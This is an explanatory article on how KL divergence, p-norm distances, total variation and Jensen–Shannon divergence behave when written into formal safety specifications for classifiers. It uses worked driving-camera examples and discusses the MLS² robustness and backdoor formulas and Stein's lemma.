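# KL divergence and p-norm distances in safety specifications for machine-learning models

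## Predicted label distributions and the requirements written about them

A safety specification for a machine-learning model is a precise requirement that the model either meets or fails. Most classifiers output probabilities, so many specifications limit the distance between two probability distributions. These may be the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels before and after a change to the input, or distributions over the model's internal parameters before and after a change to the training data. Two common measures of that distance are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between probabilities, and p-norm distance, which is calculated from the differences between them. The choice matters because a model can meet a numerical limit under one distance and exceed the same limit under another.

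### From scores to probabilities

A model's predicted label distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible labels for one input, which sum to 1. For example, a classifier that chooses among three labels for an image from a car's front camera might output 0.90 for clear road, 0.09 for cyclist and 0.01 for pedestrian. Software that receives this output may use only the most probable label, or it may use the whole distribution, for instance by braking whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.05.

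A neural network does not compute these probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(y | x, w) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here x is the input, w is the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), z_y is the logit of label y, and the sum runs over all labels k. Logits of 4.5, 2.2 and 0 have exponentials of about 90, 9 and 1. Dividing these by their total of 100 gives the distribution above. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference of 2.3 between clear road and cyclist is about the natural logarithm of 10, the ratio of 0.90 to 0.09. Since exponentials are always positive, softmax gives every label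 a probability above zero.

The formula takes one setting of the weights as given. A Bayesian treatment keeps a distribution over all possible settings. It starts from a prior, P(w), and after the training data d arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior over weights:

P(w | d) = P(d | w) P(w) / P(d)

According to lecture slides on Bayesian deep learning from the Algorithmic Intelligence Lab at KAIST, a Korean university, the probability assigned to a model's weights expresses a degree of belief about their values and does not make the weights themselves random.

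A Bayesian model predicts a label by computing P(y | x, w) for each setting of the weights and averaging the results, weighted by the posterior. The lecture notes *Probabilistic modeling* split this into two steps, computing the posterior and then computing an integral, and add that the integral may be intractable. For a network with millions of weights it nearly always is, so practitioners average over a sample of settings drawn from an approximate posterior instead.

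An averaged prediction can hide disagreement between plausible settings. Suppose the posterior puts 0.75 on a setting A that outputs (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) for the image and 0.25 on a setting B that outputs (0.78, 0.21, 0.01). The averaged prediction is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the same distribution we started from, but B gives a cyclist about four times the probability that A does. Checking a requirement on the averaged prediction alone cannot reveal this disagreement, but checking one on the posterior, or on every plausible setting separately, could.

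### The parts of a requirement

Nobody can check the requirement "The classifier's output should not change much when the image is slightly noisy" until its author settles five things.

1. The inputs it covers. These may be a single image, every image within some amount of noise of it, or images as they turn up on real roads. The author must also say whether the limit has to hold for every covered input or only for most of them.
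2. The two distributions. The reference distribution serves as the standard. The tested distribution is the one that the requirement compares with it.
3. The distance between them.
4. The threshold, the number that the distance must not cross.
5. The side of the threshold on which the distance must stay. Usually it must stay below. It must stay above when the reference is something to avoid, as in the uncertainty requirement of Xu, Ruan and Huang, where the reference is the uniform distribution and a prediction close to it means that the model cannot tell the labels apart.

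A complete requirement might be that, for every disturbance r of size at most c, the total variation distance between the classifier's predicted label distributions for x and x + r is at most 0.05.

This requirement concerns two runs of the model, one on x and one on x + r, so a counterexample is always a pair of inputs. Computer scientists call such a requirement a k-safety property, where k is the number of runs that a counterexample needs. NOMOS, a specification language presented in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022), can express arbitrary relations between several input–output pairs, including robustness, fairness and monotonicity. Its framework compiles each property into a program that searches for violations by testing sets of k concrete inputs. If the program finds none, the property may still fail on sets it did not test.

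Now the distances. Write P and Q for two distributions over the same labels. The KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. The order of P and Q matters. The p-norm distance is

‖P − Q‖_p = ( Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|^p )^(1/p)

and for p = ∞ it is the largest single difference, max_y |P(y) − Q(y)|. Total variation is half the 1-norm distance:

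TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation distance between two label distributions P and Q equals the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, where an event is any set of labels, such as "cyclist or pedestrian".

Suppose low sun puts glare on the image and the classifier now outputs clear road 0.80, cyclist 0.15, pedestrian 0.05. With the undisturbed distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence, the three terms of the sum are 0.106, −0.046 and −0.016, which add up to 0.044. The other distances are as follows.

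| Distance between the undisturbed and the glare distribution | Value |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, undisturbed distribution first | 0.044 nats |
| KL divergence, glare distribution first | 0.063 nats |
| 1-norm distance | 0.20 |
| 2-norm distance | 0.12 |
| ∞-norm distance | 0.10 |
| Total variation | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the classifier satisfies the requirement if the distance is KL divergence with the undisturbed distribution first, and fails under every other row of the table. So "the outputs must stay within 0.05 of each other" is not a specification, because it doesn't name the distance. "Within a KL divergence of 0.05" is still slightly incomplete, because it doesn't give the order of the two distributions.

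The same measures apply to beliefs about weights, but because weights are continuous, probability densities replace the label probabilities and integrals replace the sums. Ghahramani uses both kinds of measure in his slides, *Bayesian Learning*. He considers two Bayesians who start with different priors but agree on which parameter values are possible, and who then see the same data. As the data grow without limit, their posteriors converge in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors give to any event. If no parameter value describes the data source correctly, the posterior concentrates around the value that minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution of the data to the model's. Ghahramani presents both results as sketches that need regularity conditions.

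### MLS² and its building blocks

The question of which distance to write into a formula arises most directly in MLS², a specification language that Xiaowei Huang, Wenjie Ruan, Qiyi Tang and Xingyu Zhao introduced in a 2022 conference paper. Bensalem, Huang and colleagues (2024) published an extended journal version, *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation*. The article starts from the historical lack of contact between formal methods, which use rigorous mathematics to specify and verify software, and machine learning, which improves a parameterised model step by step from data.

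A formula in such a language combines atoms, the smallest statements that can be true or false, by means of words like "and", "not" and "for every". In conventional software an atom might be "the speed is below 50". A learned model needs atoms about probabilities. Huang, in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, lists the ingredients from which MLS² builds them:

- the posterior over weights, P(W | d);
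- the data distribution, from which inputs come;
- the distribution of predicted labels;
- a distance between two distributions, such as KL divergence or a p-norm distance.

A distance on its own is just a number. It becomes part of an atom once the author compares it with a threshold.

According to the abstract of Bensalem and colleagues, MLS² can express ten known safety and security properties with these components. Some concern the trained model, while others concern its training data or what an outsider can extract from it.

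| Property | What is at stake |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model performs on new data about as well as on its training data |
| Uncertainty | The model's probabilities show when it cannot tell the labels apart |
| Robustness | A small disturbance of the input has little effect on the prediction |
| Data poisoning | An attacker alters the training data to alter what the model learns |
| Backdoor | A planted pattern in the input brings out a label of the attacker's choice |
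| Model stealing | An outsider builds a copy of the model from its answers |
| Membership inference | An outsider works out whether a given record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | An outsider reconstructs training inputs from the model's outputs |
| Interpretability | People can obtain a usable explanation of a prediction |
| Fairness | Predictions do not depend improperly on attributes such as sex or ethnicity |

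Several of these requirements lend themselves to a distance between distributions, though others hardly need one. For data poisoning, one natural choice is the distance between the posteriors with and without the suspect data.

### The robustness formula

Huang writes out two of the ten properties as examples. The one for robustness reads:

φ_rob(w, x) ≜ □( inference ⇒ φ¹_rob(w, x) )

φ¹_rob(w, x) ≜ ∀r : ‖r‖₂ ≤ c ⇒ |P(Y | x + r, w)(ŷ) − P(Y | x, w)(ŷ)| ≤ ε_rob

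The sign ≜ means "stands for", and the box □ means "at all times". The first line therefore limits the requirement to inference, when the trained model is in use. In the second line, r is a disturbance added to the input, ∀r means "for every r", and ŷ is the predicted label. The requirement is that, whenever the model is in use, no disturbance of size at most c changes the probability of the predicted label by more than ε_rob.

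The 2-norm in this formula measures the disturbance of the input, though readers who know "L2 attacks" and "L∞ attacks" from robustness research may take it for a distance between predictions. On the output side, the formula uses only the change in the probability of one label, not KL divergence or a p-norm distance between whole distributions. Huang's earlier slides, *Algorithmic Perspectives on the Certification of Machine Learning*, have the same formula.

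Suppose the disturbance swaps the probabilities of the two minor labels, so that the classifier outputs clear road 0.90, cyclist 0.01, pedestrian 0.09. The probability of clear road is unchanged, so the formula holds even with ε_rob set to zero. But the probability of a pedestrian has risen ninefold, past the 5 per cent at which the car in our example would brake. The ∞-norm distance and the total variation between the two distributions are both 0.08, and the KL divergence is 0.18 nats, so the change would violate a limit of 0.05 on any of them.

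The ∞-norm distance is the largest change in probability over all labels, so a classifier that keeps it below ε_rob also keeps the change in any one label below ε_rob and satisfies Huang's formula. The converse does not hold. A classifier can satisfy the formula and still exceed ε_rob in ∞-norm distance, and how far it can exceed it depends on how much probability the predicted label leaves to the others. If clear road has probability 0.90, only 0.10 can shift among the other labels, compared with 0.60 if clear road had probability 0.40.

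One clear advantage of the narrower formula is that a verifier only needs to bound a single output of the network. Whether that is worth the loss depends on how the rest of the system uses the output. It may well be for a car that acts on the top label alone, but not for one that uses the pedestrian probability, which the formula leaves out.

### The backdoor formula

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants through the training data. The attacker might slip in images of roads with a particular sticker on a lamp post, all labelled "clear road", in the hope that the trained model will report a clear road wherever the sticker appears. Huang formalises the absence of this weakness as follows, with d_train for the ordinary training data, d_adv for the attacker's additions and y_adv for the attacker's label:

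φ_bac(w, d_train, d_adv) ≜ ¬♢( training ∧ φ²_bac(d_train) ∧ ¬φ²_bac(d_train ∪ d_adv) )

φ²_bac(d) ≜ ¬∃r ∀x ∀y : E[ P(Y | x + r, w)(y_adv) ] ≥ E[ P(Y | x + r, w)(y) ]

The diamond ♢ means "at some time", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∃r means "there is an r". Each E is an average over weights w drawn from the posterior P(W | d). The second line defines a model as resistant if no single trigger r, added to every input, makes the attacker's label at least as probable as every other label in the averaged prediction. The first line means that training never reaches a point where the model would be resistant with the ordinary data but not with the attacker's data mixed in. Huang also gives a version of the resistance condition for one fixed setting of the weights.

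This formula compares two training sets, and hence two posteriors, only by which label is most probable. It contains no distance between distributions and no threshold. Poisoned data that raises the probability of the attacker's label from 0.02 to 0.45 on every input still satisfies the formula if another label keeps 0.55.

Read literally, the formula is lenient in other ways too. A trigger counts only if it works on every input, so a model still qualifies as resistant if one sticker fools it on all images but one. This is a real gap, and a working specification would probably replace "every input" with "most inputs". A model that was vulnerable before the attacker added any data also satisfies φ_bac trivially, because the condition on the ordinary data is already false. That is defensible, since the property is meant to isolate the harm done by the added data. The formulas are illustrations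 on a slide, and it would be unfair to treat them as finished requirements, but they show that a requirement's strictness depends heavily on parts other than the distance.

### The status of KL divergence in MLS²

In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Huang, Ruan, Tang and Zhao note that there are many measures of the distance between distributions. They say that they use KL divergence as an example and believe the formalism extends to other measures, but they don't explain there why they chose KL. On the slides, Huang shows no preference for KL and lists both KL divergence and the p-norm distance after "such as".

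Replacing one distance with another changes the meaning of a requirement, even though the language's grammar allows it. An atom needs a number to compare with a threshold, and any of the distances above supplies one. But a threshold chosen for one distance does not carry over to another, as the glare image showed. If KL divergence is replaced with total variation in a formula and the threshold stays at 0.05, the result is a different specification.

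Bensalem and colleagues recommend global optimisation for checking the formula. To verify that a distance stays below a threshold for every permitted disturbance, the method searches for the disturbance that makes the distance largest and compares that maximum with the threshold. Many of these methods give a bound on how far the largest distance found so far can lie from the true maximum. If the largest distance found is 0.03 and the bound is 0.01, the true maximum is at most 0.04, so the distance stays below a threshold of 0.05.

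It is less clear how much of MLS² such methods can currently handle. In *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, a keynote at a formal-methods conference, Huang (2022) said that existing verification techniques scale poorly, mostly deal with robustness, and handle only deterministic quantities, although most problems in machine learning are statistical. These techniques do not cover a distance between two posteriors over weights. Huang also doubts that human experts can always write a complete specification, because the environment is uncertain and the model keeps changing as it learns.

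### Where other languages put the distance

Other specification languages for learned systems do not include distances in their basic vocabulary. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a past-time temporal logic whose atoms are events. This suits a requirement about what a vehicle detected and when. To limit how far a distribution may move, a specification writer would first have to define that limit as an event.

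Yusuke Kawamoto's *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) uses logic to formalise the performance, robustness and fairness of classifiers. He described it as the first logical formalisation of statistical properties of machine learning. A longer version, *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020), extends statistical epistemic logic to the same three properties and shows relationships among them, such as those between different levels of robustness.

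Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, usually models knowledge with a set of possible worlds. An observer knows a statement if it is true in every world that the observer cannot tell apart from the actual one. In the statistical version, the worlds have probability distributions, and two worlds are indistinguishable when their distributions are close enough. The distance is therefore part of the semantics, the rules that determine when a formula is true, while the formula itself expresses only what an observer can or cannot know.

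Kawamoto's scope is narrower than that of MLS². He considers only properties testable with a dataset and sets aside the quality of the training data, which excludes poisoning and backdoors. He also states that his 2019 paper provides no methods for checking or guaranteeing the properties it formalises.

Leaving the distance out of the formulas keeps them short and lets a logician study how robustness and fairness relate without first choosing between KL divergence and total variation. This is a drawback for a safety requirement, though. An engineer who has only the formula and a threshold of 0.05 cannot tell whether the image with glare violates the requirement, because the answer depends on a distance that someone chose elsewhere.

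## What KL divergence penalises

Of the six distances between the undisturbed prediction and the prediction under glare, only the KL divergence with the undisturbed prediction as its first argument was below 0.05. The glare raised the probability of a pedestrian fivefold, which is the change a driver would worry about most, yet the pedestrian's term in the KL sum was negative.

### The sum, label by label

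Each term of D(P‖Q) is a log-ratio, ln(P(y)/Q(y)), weighted by P(y), the probability that the first distribution gives to the label. The log-ratio is positive for labels to which P gives more probability than Q does, and negative for labels to which P gives less. The pedestrian label has the largest log-ratio of the three in size, ln(0.01/0.05) or −1.61, but its weight is 0.01, so its term is only −0.016. The log-ratio for clear road is only 0.12, but its weight is 0.90, so its term is 0.106, more than twice the final total.

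A negative term does not mean that the change to that label brought the distributions closer together. Any probability that one label gains must come from other labels, and the sum as written puts the cost where the probability was lost. A small rearrangement gives a fairer account. Add Q(y) − P(y) to every term. Both distributions sum to 1, so these additions cancel and the total stays the same:

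D(P‖Q) = Σ_y [ P(y) ln( P(y)/Q(y) ) − P(y) + Q(y) ]

| Label | Undisturbed (P) | Glare (Q) | Original term | Adjusted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Cyclist | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.046 | 0.014 |
| Pedestrian | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.016 | 0.024 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

After the adjustment, the pedestrian accounts for more than half of the divergence and clear road for about a seventh.

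No adjusted term can be negative. The curve of the natural logarithm never rises above its tangent at 1, so ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = Q(y)/P(y) and multiplying by P(y) gives P(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)) ≤ Q(y) − P(y). The adjusted term, P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) − P(y) + Q(y), is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only if the two probabilities are the same. The divergence is the sum of these terms, so it is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, a result known as Gibbs' inequality.

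### Excess log loss

If P gives the true frequency of each label, D(P‖Q) is the extra average log loss from forecasting Q instead of P. Log loss is a common penalty for probabilistic forecasts, equal to −ln Q(y) when y is the right label. The loss is 0.22 nats if Q gives the right label a probability of 0.80, and 4.6 nats if it gives 0.01. Over many cases, Q's average loss is −Σ P(y) ln Q(y), which is lowest when Q = P.

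Suppose that, among many images like the one in the example, 90 per cent show a clear road, 9 per cent a cyclist and 1 per cent a pedestrian. The undisturbed prediction then has an average loss of 0.358 nats and the glare prediction 0.402, and the gap is the 0.044 in the table. Information theorists describe this gap as wasted message length, because a code designed for Q needs about 0.063 bits more per label than one designed for P.

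If the reference assigns probability 1 to the correct label, the KL divergence reduces to −ln Q(y), the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. In a robustness requirement, though, the reference is the model's own output on the clean image, and that output may be wrong. The divergence can be read as excess loss only if the clean-image prediction matches the true frequencies, in which case glare adds 0.044 nats to the loss on average. If the glare prediction matches the true frequencies better, the disturbance has improved the forecast, but the requirement still counts the improvement as a deviation. The excess-loss reading also depends on using log loss as the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, another common rule, the excess loss is the squared 2-norm distance.

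### How quickly samples reveal their source

Statistics supplies a second reading. An observer receives n labels, drawn independently, and knows that they all come from P or all from Q. The observer can make two mistakes: naming Q when the source is P, or naming P when the source is Q. Suppose the first mistake may have a probability of at most ε, a fixed number. Stein's lemma, which Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024) state in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, gives the lowest achievable probability e of the second mistake:

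ln e = −n D(P‖Q) + o(n)

Here o(n) stands for terms that become negligible relative to n as n grows. So in the long run each additional label divides the error by about exp(D(P‖Q)).

The observer's best strategy is to add up ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over the n labels received and to name P if the total is high enough. KL divergence is by definition the expected log-ratio under P, so when P is the source, the average log-ratio per label settles near D(P‖Q). To rarely name Q when P is the source, the observer has to name P for sequences whose total is about n D(P‖Q). Q gives each of these sequences only about exp(−n D(P‖Q)) times the probability that P gives it, so the chance that Q produces one of them is also about exp(−n D(P‖Q)). No strategy achieves a better exponent, as *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) also states.

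For the undisturbed and glare predictions, the leading term of the formula gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of the second error after about 157 labels. If the observer instead caps the chance of wrongly naming the undisturbed prediction, the exponent is 0.063 and the number of labels falls to about 110. *Geometric approach to quantum statistical inference* (2020) traces the asymmetry of KL divergence to this difference between the two best error rates.

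The order of the arguments in KL divergence is easy to get wrong. In *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026) cap the error under a distribution P₀ and give the exponent of the other error as D(P₁‖P₀), whereas the standard lemma has D(P₀‖P₁). The mistake doesn't affect the result in their first test case, two bell curves of equal width, because both orders give 0.5 nats. For most pairs of distributions, it would change the predicted error.

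Stein's lemma also gives poor estimates for small samples. Lungu and Kontoyiannis give the example of two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.6 (P) and one with probability 0.25 (Q), each tossed 50 times. The lemma gives an estimated second error of about one in a million. The best achievable second error is 0.001 when the first error is capped at 0.016, and 0.098 when it is capped at 0.00006. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about a thousand in the first case and nearly a hundred thousand in the second, because the lemma neglects terms that become large under a strict cap.

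According to *On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (2023), the lemma suits situations in which one kind of error is much worse than the other. Many safety problems fit this description, because a missed hazard is far worse than a false alarm. If an observer instead wants both error rates to be equally small, the required sample size depends, up to constant factors, on the squared Hellinger distance, ½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))². Pensia, Jog and Loh, in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024), extend this result to unequal error rates, using a formula based on variants of the Hellinger distance and of the Jensen–Shannon divergence discussed below.

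For a single prediction, this is only a way to interpret the number and provides no guarantee. The software receives the probabilities themselves, so nobody usually draws 157 labels from one softmax output. Aksoy and colleagues point out that a classifier normally decides from one input, while Stein's lemma concerns many. This interpretation applies more directly to a language model, which samples its output token by token and whose KL divergences add up over the tokens.

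### Small changes

Let Q(y) = P(y) + δ(y), where each change δ(y) is small compared with P(y). Using ln(1 + t) ≈ t − t²/2, the adjusted term for each label becomes δ(y)²/(2P(y)), and so

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Σ_y δ(y)² / P(y)

For small changes in a model's output probabilities, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence. An engineer who wants to cut the permitted changes to a tenth of their size must cut the divergence threshold to about a hundredth of its value.

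Because of the division, the same change in probability increases the divergence more when the label is rare. Moving 0.001 of probability from clear road to cyclist gives a divergence of 0.000006 nats. Moving it from clear road to pedestrian gives 0.000047, nearly eight times as much. Safety engineers often want this, because an extra 0.001 matters more for a label that started at 0.01 than for one that started at 0.09. It is less desirable when the rare labels are irrelevant, such as a thousand kinds of road sign that the car never acts on.

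The approximation becomes inaccurate once a change is comparable to the original probability. For the pedestrian under glare, δ is 0.04 and P is 0.01. The formula gives 0.08 for that label, while the exact adjusted term is 0.024. The approximation is also the same for both orders of the arguments, but for large changes the order considerably affects the exact divergence.

### Which distribution comes first

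Two further disturbances of the same image show the effect. In one, the probability of a cyclist falls from 0.09 to 0.0001, and the probability of clear road rises by the same amount. In the other, the probability of a pedestrian rises from 0.01 to 0.30, and that of clear road falls by the same amount.

| Change from the undisturbed prediction | Undisturbed first | Disturbed first |
|---|---|---|
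| Cyclist falls from 0.09 to 0.0001 | 0.53 nats | 0.09 nats |
| Pedestrian rises from 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.32 nats | 0.78 nats |

When the reference comes first, its probabilities are the weights, so the divergence is large if the tested distribution gives almost no probability to a label that has substantial probability under the reference. When the tested distribution comes first, the divergence is large if that distribution gives high probability to a label whose reference probability is near zero. A threshold of 0.2 nats would catch both disturbances if the undisturbed prediction came first, but would miss the one that removes the cyclist from the prediction if the disturbed prediction came first.

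For a car, overlooking a cyclist is usually worse than braking when nobody is there, which is a reason to put the reference distribution first. For a filter, outputting a forbidden category is worse than omitting an allowed one, so the tested distribution belongs first. If both failures matter, a specification can limit the divergence in both orders.

### Infinite values

If P gives a label positive probability and Q gives it zero, the log-ratio is infinite and so is the divergence of P from Q. A zero in P adds nothing to the divergence, because 0 ln 0 counts as 0 by convention. Stein's lemma helps explain the infinite value, since an observer who sees a label that Q never produces knows for certain that the source is P.

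Softmax probabilities are always positive in theory, but rounding can make them zero. In 16-bit half precision, a label whose logit is 18 below the largest gets a probability of exactly zero. Zeros also arise when the reference consists of observed frequencies, since 200 images may contain no pedestrians, or when the reference is a single correct label. If a single correct label is the second argument, the KL divergence is infinite for every softmax prediction that gives any probability to another label.

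A tiny change in Q can make the divergence infinite. Suppose P gives a label a probability of 10⁻¹² and Q gives it 10⁻³⁰⁰. The term for this label is less than a billionth of a nat. If rounding then turns Q's value into zero, the term becomes infinite, although no user of the classifier could notice the change. Because of how the computer stores numbers, a requirement that the divergence stay below a threshold then fails, and a requirement that it stay above one passes.

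The simplest remedy is smoothing, which replaces Q with a mixture, Q′ = (1 − λ)Q + λU, where U is the uniform distribution over the m labels and λ is a small number. Q′ gives every label a probability of at least λ/m, so the divergence D(P‖Q′) is at most ln(m/λ).

The drawback of smoothing is that λ becomes part of the specification. For example, if P is the undisturbed prediction (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and Q = (0.91, 0.09, 0) gives the pedestrian zero probability, the smoothed divergence is 0.004 nats with λ = 0.01 and 0.093 nats with λ = 0.000001. Under a threshold of 0.05, the classifier passes with the first setting and fails with the second. Heavier smoothing also hides real differences between probabilities well below λ/m. And if the engineer smooths only the second distribution, two identical predictions no longer have a divergence of zero. With λ = 0.01, the undisturbed prediction is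 0.0005 nats from its own smoothed version. Smoothing both distributions fixes this last problem but not the others.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the extra constant. It compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is positive wherever P or Q is, so neither part can be infinite. P(y) and Q(y) are also at most twice M(y), so the result is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) gives the same maximum as 1 bit, which two distributions reach if they have no label in common. Swapping P and Q no longer changes the result, and the square root of the divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from P to R through Q is never shorter than going directly. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality in general.

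JSD also has a sampling interpretation. Richter and colleagues show that, for an observer who initially considers P and Q equally likely, ln(1/ε)/JSD labels, with JSD in nats, are enough to bring the average of the two error probabilities down to ε. For the undisturbed and glare predictions, JSD is 0.0125 nats, so about 550 labels are enough for an average error probability of one in a thousand.

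For small changes JSD is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so a limit of 0.05 is much looser on JSD. The difference is far greater when Q drops a label entirely. In the pedestrian example above, where p = 0.01, D(P‖Q) is infinite while JSD is only 0.0035 nats, because a label with probability p under one distribution and zero under the other contributes just ½ p ln 2 to JSD. Using JSD to avoid infinite values may therefore also let the loss of a rare label go undetected.

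The vanished cyclist scores 0.03 nats on JSD and the sudden pedestrian 0.10. Because JSD is symmetric, an author who considers the first more dangerous cannot reverse the ranking by swapping the arguments. JSD also can't be interpreted as the excess log loss of one forecast against a fixed standard, because M changes whenever the tested distribution does. It is a reasonable choice for comparing two models when neither is the standard. For a requirement with a clear reference, light smoothing with a published λ seems better.

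### A requirement to stay away from the uniform distribution

*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) proposes a requirement in which the order of the arguments matters a great deal. It defines an "uncertainty example" as an input that a person can label easily but for which the network's prediction is uncertain. Xu, Ruan and Huang worry that in shared driving, the system might hand back control because its prediction is uncertain, when the driver has stopped concentrating because the road looks easy and they trust the system to cope.

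The network's prediction f(x) must therefore stay more than ε away from the uniform distribution U. Their text calls the distance the KL divergence from f(x) to the uniform distribution, and the printed expression is

−Σ_l (1/m) ln( m f_l(x) )

where f_l(x) is the probability of label l. Moving the minus sign inside the logarithm turns this into Σ (1/m) ln( (1/m)/f_l(x) ), which is D(U‖f). The wording does not settle the order, because some writers use "from Q to P" for D(P‖Q) and others for D(Q‖P). A reader who takes f as the first argument would implement D(f‖U).

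The two versions can differ on which of two predictions is more certain. Handwritten digit recognition, for example, has ten labels. One prediction might assign a probability of 0.49996 to each of two labels and 0.00001 to each of the other eight. Another might assign 0.91 to one label and 0.01 to each of the other nine.

| Distance from uniform, in nats | Torn between two labels | Confident |
|---|---|---|
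| D(U‖f), as printed | 7.05 | 1.85 |
| D(f‖U) | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.42 | 0.38 |

A larger distance is meant to indicate a clearer decision, but with the expression as printed and a threshold of 2 nats, the uncertain prediction passes and the confident one fails.

This is because D(U‖f) gives every label a weight of one tenth, so the eight labels with near-zero probability carry 80 per cent of the total weight. Each contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.00001), or 0.92 nats. The two labels tied for the highest probability contribute −0.16 nats each. Dividing the eight small probabilities by ten would add another 1.84 nats and leave the other two labels tied. If one of the eight probabilities rounds to zero, the divergence is infinite and the prediction passes any threshold.

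D(f‖U) weights each label by the probability the prediction gives it, so the eight labels hardly count. It equals ln m minus the prediction's entropy (its average log loss if its probabilities are right), and for ten labels it ranges from 0 to 2.30. It ranks the two predictions correctly but gives them similar values. A prediction that gives no label more than 0.5 can score at most ln 5 (1.609), so a threshold of 1.61 would reject every such prediction. It would also reject many fairly clear predictions, because the top label needs a probability of about 0.87 to pass if the rest is spread evenly.

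Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same flaw as the printed expression, but to a lesser degree. Half of it is an average under U, which still gives most of its weight to labels that the network assigns little or no probability.

None of this defeats the main purpose of Xu, Ruan and Huang, which is to find inputs near the point where all decision boundaries meet and the network confuses every label with every other. They remark that such regions are sparse and hard to find. Close to the uniform distribution, the order of the arguments hardly matters. If five labels have probability 0.08 and five have 0.12, both orders give 0.020 nats, so a small threshold rejects that prediction either way. They also present the condition as necessary for a safe decision, which leaves room for further conditions. In one of their experiments, a search that altered an image in small steps brought the divergence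 down to 0, where the network gave every label the same probability.

The paper's definition of an undecided network is broader, however. It covers any prediction in which no label leads the others by a set margin, including a tie between two labels. With a small ε, the torn prediction passes the KL condition whichever order the arguments are in. A condition that the paper introduces for robustness is better suited to such cases, because it requires the gap between two labels' probabilities to exceed a set amount. The gap between the top two labels is 0 for the torn prediction and 0.90 for the confident one. A specification meant to catch ties should include this condition, whichever KL divergence it uses.

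Xu, Ruan and Huang also offer a generalised version, in which the prediction to avoid is the one for a chosen input x̂ instead of the uniform distribution U. This version keeps the equal weights of 1/m, so it equals D(U‖f(x)) − D(U‖f(x̂)), the difference between the two predictions' divergences from uniform, rather than the KL divergence between them. Suppose f(x̂) gives 0.91 to one label, f(x) gives 0.91 to another, and each gives 0.01 to every other label. The KL divergence between these contradictory predictions is 4.06 nats in either order, but the generalised expression equals 0.

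## What p-norm distances penalise

A p-norm distance depends only on the differences P(y) − Q(y), not on the original probabilities. A fall of 0.01 counts the same whether the label's probability started at 0.90 or at 0.01. The value of p determines how much one large change counts compared with several small ones. For p = 1 only the sum of the absolute changes matters, and for p = ∞ only the largest absolute change does.

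### The 1-norm and total variation

When one label gains probability, other labels must lose the same amount, so the 1-norm counts every shift twice. Total variation is half the 1-norm, so it equals the amount of probability that moved. Under glare, this was the 0.10 that the "clear road" label lost.

Total variation also measures how well an observer can guess the source of a single sample. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draws one label from the chosen distribution and shows it to the observer. The best strategy is to name whichever distribution gives that label more probability, and it succeeds with probability

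½ Σ_y max( P(y), Q(y) ) = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

In the glare example, the observer guesses the undisturbed prediction on seeing "clear road" and the glare prediction on seeing anything else. The observer is right 90 per cent of the time when the undisturbed prediction is the source and 20 per cent of the time when the glare prediction is. That averages to 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for blind guessing. This result holds exactly for a single sample, whereas Stein's lemma relates KL divergence to long runs of samples.

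### The 2-norm and the Brier score

The Brier score penalises a forecast Q by the squared 2-norm distance between Q and the outcome, where the outcome is a distribution with probability 1 on the label that occurred. If P gives the true frequencies, the average penalty is 1 − 2 Σ P(y)Q(y) + Σ Q(y)². The best forecast, Q = P, has an average penalty of 1 − Σ P(y)². The difference between these two averages is Σ (P(y) − Q(y))², the squared 2-norm distance between P and Q. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) gives this result and the corresponding result for log loss and KL divergence. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls the Brier score the standard scoring rule.

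If the undisturbed prediction is correct on average, its Brier score is 0.1818 and the glare prediction's is 0.1970. The difference of 0.0152 is the square of the 2-norm distance between the two predictions, which is 0.123.

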